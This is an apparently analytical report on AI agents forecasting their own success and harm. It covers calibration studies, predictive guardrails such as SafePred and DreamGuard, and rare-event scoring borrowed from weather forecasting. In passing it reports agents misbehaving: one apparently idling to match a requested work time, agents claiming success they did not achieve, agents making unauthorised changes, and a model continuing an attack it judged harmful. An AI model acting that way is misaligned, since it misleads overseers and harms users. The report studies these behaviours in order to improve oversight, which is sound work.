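Newer models have replaced the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and some are better calibrated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing and file handling, and handled 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. After each task, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

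Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, and Opus 4.7 was even underconfident on GAIA. Because the direction of the error can change between models, a team that replaces its agent's model should not keep using the old corrections. Resolution improved less consistently. On GAIA, the newer models' ratings roughly matched how often they succeeded overall, but were generally no better at separating successes from failures, and some were worse. On the airline cases, AUC generally rose, but most models were still severely overconfident. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their success rate even modestly by skipping the cases they were least sure of. The agents gave all these ratings after doing the work, so the improvement may not extend to forecasts.

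Some of the agents' apparent overconfidence came from flaws in the test. Of the 50 original airline cases, 24 had errors such as wrong answer keys, so an agent could solve a case and still be marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped these 24 cases, calibration improved more than any other measure.

They also ran each task five times and found that agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another. This limits the accuracy of any forecast based on the task alone. Their measure of consistency, *C*, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is an agent's success rate on a task. Since (2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), a forecaster who knew every task's exact success rate would still have an expected Brier score of (1 − *C*)/4. With a consistency of 0.6, for example, the best possible expected score would be 0.10.

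However, consistent results can still be wrong. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that return the same wrong patch on every run. Repeating a plan in a sandbox and checking that the runs agree would not expose such a mistake.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three newer models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to predict how long tasks would take them. Their forecasts were mostly too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long a job will take. Some agents can also adjust how long they run to match a stated time. When asked to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra usually finished close to the requested time, but in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish early and then slept. Overseers who reward accurate time forecasts should therefore check that the agent was working for the whole period.

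### Training agents to predict their outcomes

Prompting alone has had limited success, so researchers have begun to train agents to make more accurate predictions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted simulated household chores, several times each. At every step it stated its confidence that it would succeed, and the training rewarded it when that number was close to the eventual outcome, which counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

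The improvement in AUC needs careful interpretation, because a confidence score can rank steps well by tracking how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how far into the run the step comes. Failed attempts went on much longer than successful ones, so a late step was probably part of a failure. About 20% of the untrained agent's attempts succeeded, but these contained only about 6% of its steps. In an earlier part of the study, which used recorded runs from three simulated settings, a formula based only on the step number and the length of the output had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.86 and beat the trained agent's confidence in two of the three settings.

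The study controls for position by comparing steps at the same point in different runs, and for difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. At the first step, before the agent had any feedback, training raised the AUC across all tasks from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the version of the reward. Within a single task, the first-step AUC stayed at about chance. The agent had learned which tasks it tended to fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. Such forecasts could help an overseer decide which tasks to give the agent, but would help less with choosing between two candidate plans for the same task.

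Calibration also improved, mostly because the agent learned how often it succeeds overall. Over the first three steps, its Brier score fell from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157. Always predicting the success rate of 20% would score 0.161, so the agent went from doing worse than that constant forecast (a skill score of about −0.43) to doing slightly better (between 0.02 and 0.15).

The study repeated the training in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, and the agent got better at telling within the first few steps which attempts at the same task would succeed and which would fail. Because the agent was trained again on these games, the result shows that the method works in a second setting, but not that an agent trained on chores can forecast its success in games.

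In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) mainly trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer and then predict, before seeing the result, whether it had succeeded. Examples with wrong predictions counted double in training. On science questions, 24% of the answers that the model predicted were right were wrong by the end of training, compared with 34% under ordinary training. On tasks with software tools, the share was 34%, compared with 41%.

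These figures can't show whether the model's calibration or resolution improved, because its predictions were "success", "failure" or "unsure" rather than probabilities, and the researchers measured them on the training examples. On the science questions, the model seldom predicted failure at any stage, so much of the drop in overconfident failures probably came from better answers on those examples. In a conversational task, a stronger weighting cut overconfident failures further, but the model then predicted failure almost every time. The method worked on several tasks and on a larger model, but the researchers did new training each time, so there is no evidence that the predictions carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

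### Reading confidence from a finished run

A separate model can also estimate success from how the agent worked. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) describe one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). The method summarises these probabilities over a whole run in 48 numbers, including measures of how uncertain the token predictions were at the first and last steps and how much that uncertainty varied. A simple formula, fitted to past runs, turns these numbers into a probability of success.

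Most of the gain was in calibration, with some in resolution. On graduate-level science questions, calibration error fell from 0.45, for the agent's own stated confidence, to 0.10, and AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but AUC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

The researchers also fitted the formula on one kind of task and used it on another, which tests directly whether the gain carries over:

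| Fitted on | Used on | Calibration error (fitted on the target task) | AUC (fitted on the target task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | Questions that combine several facts | 0.07 (0.08) | 0.73 (0.73) |
| Simple factual questions | Graduate-level science | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.71) |
| Multiple-choice exam | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.65 (0.64) |
| Seven sets of questions | GAIA | 0.12 (0.14) | 0.65 (0.69) |

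The formula transferred well between similar question types. On Humanity's Last Exam, it ranked the runs as well as a formula fitted on that benchmark, but its probabilities were badly wrong. An organisation could then keep the ranking and recalibrate the probabilities on a sample of the new tasks. Fitting the formula on seven varied sets gave good calibration on GAIA but made the ranking somewhat worse.

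An overseer can't use this method as it stands to preview a run, because it needs the finished run. It also needs token probabilities, which Rabanser and colleagues note that ordinary users of models such as Claude can't get. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) requires even deeper access, because it uses the internal states of small coding models as they choose actions to predict whether they will succeed.

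### What success leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of success would not predict the damage done by plans that succeed. Suppose that 25 of the database agent's 40 outages came from such plans. For instance, the agent split the table correctly, but customers could not place orders while it did so. The agent could correctly give all 25 plans a high probability of success, and the overseer would still have no warning of the outages. The same problem arises with the office agents that made unauthorised changes while achieving the user's goal.

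Agents may also mistake the absence of error messages for success. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business-management software and found that it almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. The software rejected badly formed requests but accepted well-formed ones that broke company policy. In one case, the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards must be kept in a fridge and wrote working code that followed it.

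Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately from success and leave it out of their overall reliability score, so that good average performance can't hide rare, severe harm. In the airline cases, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. An agent passes an airline case if the final database is correct, so it could change the right booking without checking the customer's identity and still count as successful.

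## How well agents predict harm

A guardrail is software that checks an agent's actions and can stop them. A reactive guardrail checks whether a proposed action looks safe at that moment. A predictive guardrail uses a world model to forecast the action's consequences, and warns the agent or blocks the action before it runs. These forecasts resemble the harm items in a plan preview, except that they usually cover one action at a time, and software rather than an overseer responds to them.

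*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harm that a reactive guardrail would probably miss. An agent setting up a Python project changes the computer's system-wide Python version. The project now runs, but the change breaks the package manager and other important services that depended on the old version, and fixing them may require reinstalling the system.

### Two predictive guardrails

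SafePred uses a language model as its world model. Before each action, the model receives the task, a text version of the screen, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps, the proposed action and a list of safety rules. It predicts how the action will change the screen and affect the rest of the task, for example by making a change that is hard to undo. It doesn't simulate the later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues considered such simulations unreliable. The model then lists the rules the action would break, and SafePred converts the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

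DreamGuard (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts in numbers instead of words. It keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the run so far and predicts what the summary will be after the proposed action. It uses that prediction to calculate the risk that the action will cause harm immediately and the risk that the run is heading towards harm. The second risk matters when, for example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file.

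Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard to recognise such sequences by giving the steps before a harmful action a target value that rose as the harm approached. The target was 0.26 three steps before the harm, 0.51 two steps before and 1 at the last step before it. In use, DreamGuard passes, holds or blocks each action, using thresholds chosen on safe runs to limit false alarms. Each check takes about 0.025 seconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

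### What the developers reported

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks. From OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, they used the 100 tasks that involve planted hostile instructions or the agent's own misbehaviour. WASP consists of web tasks with hostile instructions planted in the pages. They compared it with a general safety prompt and with HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail:

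| Safeguard | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| Safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77% | 55% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules and, on OS-Harm, whether it had completed the task. On WASP, fixed rules determined task completion.

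Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on part of SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, and tested it on the rest. It stopped 96.3% of unsafe runs before the first harmful action, by an average of 3.6 steps, and interrupted 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe ones. If the test was that small, the 95% interval around the 96.3% figure is about 80% to nearly 100%. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and interrupted 10% to 29% of safe ones.

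In a live test, DreamGuard checked a GPT-5.1 agent's actions in 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases with simulated tools. The safety rate in the unsafe cases rose from 19% without a guardrail to 73% with DreamGuard, while the success rate in the harmless cases fell only from 94% to 90%.

SafePred did much worse in these tests than in its developers' own. In the live test, its rates were 42% and 67%. On SafetyDrift, it intervened in 37% of unsafe runs and 44% of safe ones, so its warnings were, if anything, a sign that a run was safe. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, and SafePred was designed for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Still, the results suggest that a guardrail's performance on one benchmark may not carry over to an organisation's own work.

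### Testing the predictions separately

A system's overall safety rate can't show whether its predictions were right. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines separately whether the predictions were accurate, whether they made agents safer, and whether the agents used their content. The paper uses HarnessAudit, a set of digital workflows with limits on tools, files and information sharing, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks.

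The accuracy tests gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and the next proposed action. The models predicted whether that action would break a safety rule, and whether later actions would, up to the sixth action in digital workflows and the third in household tasks. In some tests the models had the full rules for the task. In others they had only rules from other tasks or, for household tasks, general safety advice.

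Models with good overall accuracy often had low hit rates, which can happen when most actions are harmless. For example, a model that predicted 10 of the database agent's 40 outages and raised no false alarms would be correct on 98.5% of the 2,000 plans. Some of the less accurate models in the study had steadier hit rates, so an organisation that picked the most accurate model could miss more harm. The models also often failed to identify any of the rules that an action broke. An overseer who received a warning without that information would know that something was wrong but not what to fix.

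Hit rates often fell after the first action, even when accuracy stayed about the same. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept a comparatively stable hit rate on digital workflows when it predicted later actions directly. Some models' results on household tasks also recovered at the third action.

These results may understate how well an agent could preview a fixed plan. The models had to predict both what the agent would do next and what harm it would cause, whereas a plan preview starts from a list of steps. The scoring also required the exact step, so a model that predicted a leak one action too early got both actions wrong. But an overseer deciding whether to approve a whole plan mainly needs to know whether the leak will happen at all.

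### Does prediction catch delayed harm?

The main argument for predictive guardrails is that they catch delayed harm that reactive checks miss. Chen and colleagues picked out 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as insecure code or passwords stored as plain text. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail, in 41 with HarmonyGuard and in all 44 with SafePred. When the researchers removed SafePred's long-term predictions, the number fell back to 41. DreamGuard's early interventions on SafetyDrift also support this argument.

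However, a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance, and the general safety prompt also achieved 44 out of 44. The agent completed only one task with that prompt, so SafePred was clearly more useful, but it may not have helped the agent complete more tasks than it would have without a guardrail. The reported completion rate of 35% can't be right, because no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage. The paper's other totals imply that the agent completed 11 tasks with SafePred and 10 without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harms.

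In the SafetyDrift results, GuardAgent, a reactive guardrail, intervened before the first harmful action in 87% of unsafe runs, so the results don't show that reactive checks miss delayed harm. However, GuardAgent also interrupted two thirds of the safe runs. DreamGuard's main advantage was that it raised far fewer false alarms.

To test how much of this advantage came from prediction, Lin and colleagues ran a separate experiment on ASSE-Security, a benchmark of mostly immediate hazards, in which DreamGuard scored the current state instead of the predicted next one. Without prediction, DreamGuard caught almost the same share of unsafe runs (76% instead of 77%), but its false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 25%. The version with prediction intervened early less often, in 35% of unsafe runs compared with 43%.

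There is reasonable evidence that prediction helps a guardrail tell dangerous runs from harmless ones, but much weaker evidence that it catches harm other checks would miss. None of these tests tracks the effects of an agent's changes for weeks, as the shop would have to do to discover that deleting old orders had broken the monthly invoice run.

### Advisory and binding predictions

Zhao and colleagues also measured how predictions affected four acting models, each of which normally supplied its own predictions. One condition had no predictions. In the advisory condition, the agent could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the binding condition, software checked every eligible action, blocked any whose predicted risk was too high, and required the agent to revise them.

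For digital workflows, the table gives a safety score from 0 to 100 that falls as an agent breaks more rules. For household tasks, it gives the percentage of runs that succeeded and passed every safety check.

| Acting model | Digital: none | Digital: advisory | Digital: binding | Household: none | Household: advisory | Household: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
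| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Binding predictions improved the safety score in digital workflows for all four models. In household tasks, they helped Gemini a lot, made GLM worse and changed little for the other two. The agents achieved the goal in 78% to 99% of household tasks, but at most a third of runs were also confirmed safe. Some of the others may have been safe, because the measure gives no credit when the checks are inconclusive. With inconclusive runs excluded, binding predictions raised GPT's score by 2 points instead of lowering it by 1.5.

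The binding checks used about 6.3 times as many tokens in digital workflows as running without predictions, and 3.2 times as many in household tasks. In digital workflows, they also lowered the task-completion score by 8 points for GLM and 5 for GPT, but changed it little for the other two models.

Small differences in these scores may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues reported three separate baselines for Qwen without predictions, with safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points in digital workflows is only slightly larger than that 2-point spread. When Gemini or DeepSeek supplied the predictions for Qwen, binding checks still raised Qwen's score, but by 3 to 4 points instead of 8. Advisory predictions lowered it by 5 to 6 points.

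Advisory predictions helped so little partly because agents often didn't request them. Depending on the model, agents requested them in 25% to 47% of digital workflows and in at most 16% of household tasks, where GPT never requested any. In digital workflows, agents usually changed their next action after requesting a prediction, but no more than 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

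### The test with corrupted predictions

If a guardrail works because its predictions are right, wrong predictions should make it fail. Zhao and colleagues tested this on digital workflows with binding checks. In four versions, they removed the explanation, garbled it, or replaced it with unrelated text or filler, but kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky. In a fifth version they reversed that judgement too, so that the software blocked actions the model had predicted to be safe and let through those it had predicted to be risky. A sixth replaced the prediction with the real result of trying the action in a sandbox. Qwen's main results were:

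| Feedback | Safety score | Task-completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed predictions gave the best safety score, probably because the model normally predicts that most actions are safe, so reversing its predictions blocks most of the work and leaves the agent few chances to break rules. With Gemini, reversed predictions gave a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7.

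Anyone who judged these guardrails by safety alone would choose the one whose predictions were backwards. The shop could make the same mistake with plan previews. Suppose outages halve after it introduces them. The previews may have identified the dangerous plans, or they may have been so alarming that the overseer refused half of all plans, dangerous or not. Counting completed work would show how much work was lost, but not whether the overseer refused the right plans. To find that out, the shop needs to check the predictions against outcomes and compare its results with those of a rule that refuses the same share of plans at random. Zhao and colleagues did not include such a rule, so their results can't show how much of the safety gain came from blocking the right actions.

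In the test with unrelated explanations, the software still used the model's original judgement to decide which actions to block. Safety gains may therefore still depend on valid predictions, although Zhao and colleagues take the result as a sign that they don't. Qwen could be kept safe without a meaningful explanation, but its task completion fell by 10 points, perhaps because the agent no longer knew what to fix. Gemini's safety and task completion both fell, so some agents may need the explanation more than others.

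### When a correct prediction doesn't prevent harm

Sandbox results give the agent accurate information about its next action. Replacing Gemini's predictions with these results raised its safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, and completion rose slightly. Qwen and GLM did not improve, and all three models still committed violations. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't always use correct information in later decisions. Another possible reason is that trying one action in a sandbox can't reveal harm that takes several actions to develop.

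In one simulated household run, a correct warning failed to prevent an unsafe action. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still on, but the model now estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guardrail let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check. Asking for a new prediction after each refusal gives a dangerous action another chance to get through, as does letting an agent rewrite a preview until it passes.

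A wrong prediction can also make an agent less careful. In one digital workflow, an agent was about to file a compliance report and could not undo the filing, so it asked for a prediction first. The model predicted no risk, and the agent took this as confirmation and filed the report. The evaluation recorded a breach of an access rule.

An agent may correctly judge that an action is harmful and still take it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report the UK AI Security Institute published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a security incident in simulation. Claude Mythos 5 often continued an attack even though, when asked separately, it answered that the attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models tested showed the same inconsistency.

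## Scoring warnings of rare harms

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how Finley's results started the serious study of forecast verification. Pooled over three months, they were:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
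|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert thought Finley had wrongly treated forecasting a tornado and forecasting none as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare.

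Gilbert proposed two other scores. Let *a* be the number of hits, *b* false alarms, *c* misses and *d* correct negatives, the occasions when Finley forecast no tornado and none came. Gilbert's simpler score leaves out the correct negatives:

threat score = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) = 28/123 = 0.23.

The other score subtracts the hits expected by chance. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so if Finley had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 would have been hits. Subtracting 1.8 from both the top and the bottom of the fraction gives a score of 0.22.

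The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and a random guesser had made the rest. A guesser's hit rate equals the guesser's false-alarm rate, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the infallible forecaster's share:

Peirce score = *a*/(*a* + *c*) − *b*/(*b* + *d*) = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52.

Later meteorologists rediscovered these scores and renamed them. The threat score is also called the critical success index; Gilbert's corrected version, the equitable threat score; and the Peirce score, the true skill statistic or Kuipers score.

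### The database agent's warnings

The database agent states probabilities, so the shop has to decide what counts as a warning. Suppose it counts every preview with an outage risk of at least 0.05:

| | Outage | No outage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| No warning | 16 | 1,864 | 1,880 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The agent's accuracy is 94.4%, lower than the 98.0% it would get by never warning. It warned of 24 of the 40 outages, a hit rate of 60%. It also warned about 96 of the 1,960 harmless plans, a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. Those 96 false alarms made up most of its 120 warnings, so its false-alarm ratio is 80%. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise "under 5% false alarms" to an overseer even though four in five warnings are false.

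The combined scores give conflicting results because they weight misses and false alarms differently. The last column shows, for each score, how many extra false alarms would cancel the improvement from correctly warning of one more outage. The table includes the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), a newer score designed for rare events.

| Score | Database agent | Never warning | False alarms that cancel one extra hit |
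|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 98.0% | 1 |
| Threat score | 0.18 | 0 | about 6 |
| SEDI | 0.75 | undefined | about 27 |
| Peirce score | 0.55 | 0 | 49 |

The Peirce score divides misses by 40 and false alarms by 1,960, so a miss lowers the score 49 times as much as a false alarm. If the agent warned more readily, it might catch 32 outages instead of 24 but raise 200 more false alarms. Its Peirce score would then rise to 0.65 and its SEDI to 0.80, while its threat score would fall to 0.10 and its accuracy to 84.8%. Choosing a score therefore implies a judgment about how many false alarms are worth tolerating.

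The scores are also uncertain, because they depend heavily on only 40 outages. The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 74% for the hit rate and from about 0.40 to 0.70 for the Peirce score. The hit rate for permanent data loss can't be calculated, because no such loss happened in the test.

### Why scores fade as harms get rarer

Some scores fall simply because there are fewer harms to predict. If outages were ten times rarer and the agent kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, its threat score would drop from 0.18 to 0.02, while its Peirce score would stay at 0.55. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, recommend scores that depend only on the hit rate and false-alarm rate, because the forecaster doesn't control how many events occur. They give the example of a medical test, whose chance of detecting a disease in a sick patient doesn't depend on how many people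 are sick. The shop can use such a score to compare the agent's warnings between months with few outages and months with many.

The hit rate usually falls as the event becomes more extreme. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues examined 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland in *The extreme dependency score* (2008). They repeatedly raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, each time adjusting the forecasts so that there were as many warnings as events. Random warnings would then have a hit rate equal to the base rate *p*. The hit rate of the Met Office, the UK's weather service, fell much more slowly than *p*, roughly as *p* to the power 0.21. Persistence forecasts, which repeated the previous six hours' rainfall, had a hit rate that fell faster than the Met Office's, with an exponent of about 0.48.

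The next table shows how this affects the scores. It assumes as many warnings as harms and a hit rate of *p* to the power ¼. *Verification of Rare Extreme Events* (Stephenson, Casati and Wilson, 2004) estimated that exponent for the Met Office forecasts. The odds ratio is *ad*/*bc*, which equals 1 for random warnings.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Accuracy | Threat score | Peirce score | Odds ratio | SEDI |
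|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.56 | 91.2% | 0.39 | 0.51 | 25 | 0.72 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.32 | 98.6% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 66 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.18 | 99.8% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 263 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 99.98% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1,234 | 0.61 |

As harms become rarer, accuracy approaches 100%, the threat and Peirce scores approach zero, and the odds ratio approaches infinity. Someone who looked only at the odds ratio would conclude that the agent predicts rare harms better than common ones, while someone who looked only at the Peirce score would conclude the opposite. When harms are rare enough, good and poor agents score close to the same limit on each measure, unless the good agent's hit rate stops falling. The Brier score also fails to separate good agents from poor ones when harms are very rare.

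### The extremal dependence indices

Ferro and Stephenson's indices measure how quickly the hit rate falls instead of how high it is. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the simpler one is

EDI = (ln *F* − ln *H*) / (ln *F* + ln *H*).

When there are as many warnings as harms and harms are very rare, *F* is close to the base rate *p*. If *H* scales as *p* to the power *δ*, then ln *H* is about *δ* ln *p*. The ln *p* terms cancel, so the score's limit is (1 − *δ*)/(1 + *δ*). This is 0 for random warnings, where *δ* is 1, 0.6 when *δ* is ¼, and 1 when *δ* is 0, meaning the hit rate doesn't fall as harms become rarer.

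The symmetric version also brings in 1 − *H* and 1 − *F*, the shares of outages missed and of harmless plans left alone:

SEDI = ln(*A*/*B*) / ln(*AB*), where *A* = *F*(1 − *H*) and *B* = *H*(1 − *F*).

The extra factors keep the score the same if the shop swaps the labels and treats "no outage" as the event. They hardly matter when harms are very rare. For the database agent, *H* is 0.60 and *F* is 0.049, so the score is −3.37/−4.49, or 0.75.

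SEDI is undefined if any of the four cells is empty, so the shop could not score an agent that warned of all 40 outages. EDI is defined in that case, but it equals 1 no matter how many false alarms the agent raised.

Ferro and Stephenson also recommend adjusting the forecasts first, so that there are as many warnings as events. Without this step, the limit for very rare events may reflect a change in how readily the agent warns. The database agent gave 120 warnings for 40 outages, so the shop would raise its threshold until only 40 plans drew a warning. The adjusted score measures how well the agent can pick out dangerous plans, but it doesn't describe the warnings the overseer receives. The shop should therefore also report the original ratio of warnings to outages, which is 3. *PARDIG* (2026), a system that estimates rainfall from satellite data, reports both SEDI and this ratio.

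Small samples also cause problems. If an agent issued 40 warnings at random among the 2,000 plans, it would miss every outage in about 44% of tests, and SEDI would be undefined. *Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) studied an earlier, related score, the symmetric extreme dependency score, at the same 2% base rate. Random forecasts should score zero on average, but they scored about −0.5 with 1,000 cases, and the average came within 0.01 of zero only with more than 25,000. Skill scores based on logarithms can therefore be badly biased in tests of the size most organisations could run.

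### The dispute over the right score

Forecasters still disagree about which score to use. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses the Peirce score as its main measure for yes-or-no forecasts, because the threat score changes with how common the event is. *DPSformer* (2025), a paper on a model for predicting heavy rain, says researchers often use the threat score for rare events because it ignores correct negatives. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that the Peirce score is the only adequate measure of skill in the literature.

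Ebert and Milne argue that scores must include correct negatives, because without them nobody can work out how many hits luck would have produced. The statistician Ian Jolliffe had defended leaving them out when their number is unknown, hard to define or so large that it dwarfs the other counts. Ebert and Milne reply that for rare and severe events the number is usually known and well defined.

With AI agents, a correct negative can be harder to define. Suppose the shop added 10,000 read-only queries to its test, and the agent correctly gave no warning for any of them. Accuracy would rise from 94.4% to 99.1%, the Peirce score from 0.55 to 0.59 and SEDI from 0.75 to 0.83, although the agent had predicted nothing difficult. Only the threat score would stay the same. The shop can avoid this problem and still count correct negatives if it decides before the test what counts as a plan and leaves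 out plans that could not cause the harm.

Larger units cause the opposite problem. If the shop runs 100 plans a month and each independently has a 2% risk of an outage, 87% of months will have at least one. A monthly warning of "an outage somewhere" would usually be right but wouldn't help the overseer choose which plan to stop. Ebert and Milne describe the same trade-off for avalanches, where a forecast for a whole region is easier to get right but less informative about any one slope.

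Ebert and Milne also argue that a score should start from what happened and measure how well the forecasts matched it, as the Peirce score does. The false-alarm ratio starts from the warnings and measures what share of them were false, and they reject it even as a tiebreaker between equally skilful forecasts. That may be right for ranking forecasters, but an overseer who has just received a warning needs to know how often such warnings come true. The database agent's warnings come true 20% of the time, which the Peirce score doesn't show.

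Their last requirement is that misses should cost more than false alarms when the event is severe. They compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives:

| | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Heidke score | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 5 | 1 | 98.8% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Forecaster B | 1 | 5 | 98.8% | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Forecasters A and B have the same accuracy and the same Heidke score, which is accuracy corrected for chance, but A, who missed less, has a higher Peirce score. The comparison is not quite fair, because A faced 6 events and B faced 10, but the Peirce score does penalise misses more heavily when events are rare.

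The weakness of this argument is that the Peirce score weights misses and false alarms by how rare the harm is, regardless of how bad it is. At a base rate *p* of 2%, a miss counts as much as 49 false alarms, and at 0.1% it would count as much as 999, whether the harm is a slow web page or a lost database. An extra warning on a plan with outage risk *q* raises the expected hit rate in proportion to *q*/*p* and the expected false-alarm rate in proportion to (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), so it improves the expected score whenever *q* is greater than *p*. At the 2% base rate, an agent maximizing its expected score would warn about every plan with an outage risk above 2%. Ebert and Milne accept that the Peirce score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does, and that how many are too many depends partly on how people react to them. It would be better to base the weights on how much misses and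 false alarms harm the shop.

Their list of scores also leaves out the extremal dependence indices. One of these, the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), seems to meet all three requirements: random forecasts score zero in large samples, the score depends only on the hit rate and false-alarm rate, and for the database agent it penalizes a miss about 27 times as heavily as a false alarm. The requirements therefore don't single out the Peirce score, although it is easier to calculate and can handle empty cells.

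The choice of score can change which warnings people receive. Ebert and Milne re-examined an avalanche study in which a computer looked up similar past days and gave a warning if avalanches had occurred on at least *k* of them. In the Swiss data, the Peirce score was highest at *k* = 2 and the Heidke score at *k* = 3. In the Scottish data, the Peirce score was highest at *k* = 3 and the Heidke score at *k* = 5. Never warning would have given the highest accuracy in the Swiss data.

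The safest practice is to publish all four counts, so that each overseer can calculate the score that fits the decision. The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen, whom Murphy discusses, argued in 1893 that no single number could express the worth of a set of predictions. The German marine weather service was already keeping full tables of forecasts and outcomes. The shop should also keep the stated probabilities, because a plan rated 0.06 and a plan rated 0.60 look the same in the four counts, where each is simply a warning.

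### The forecaster's dilemma

After an outage, people tend to look up what the agent predicted for that plan. If they judge the agent only on such cases, its best strategy is to predict an outage every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how judging forecasters this way discredits good ones. One of its examples is the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

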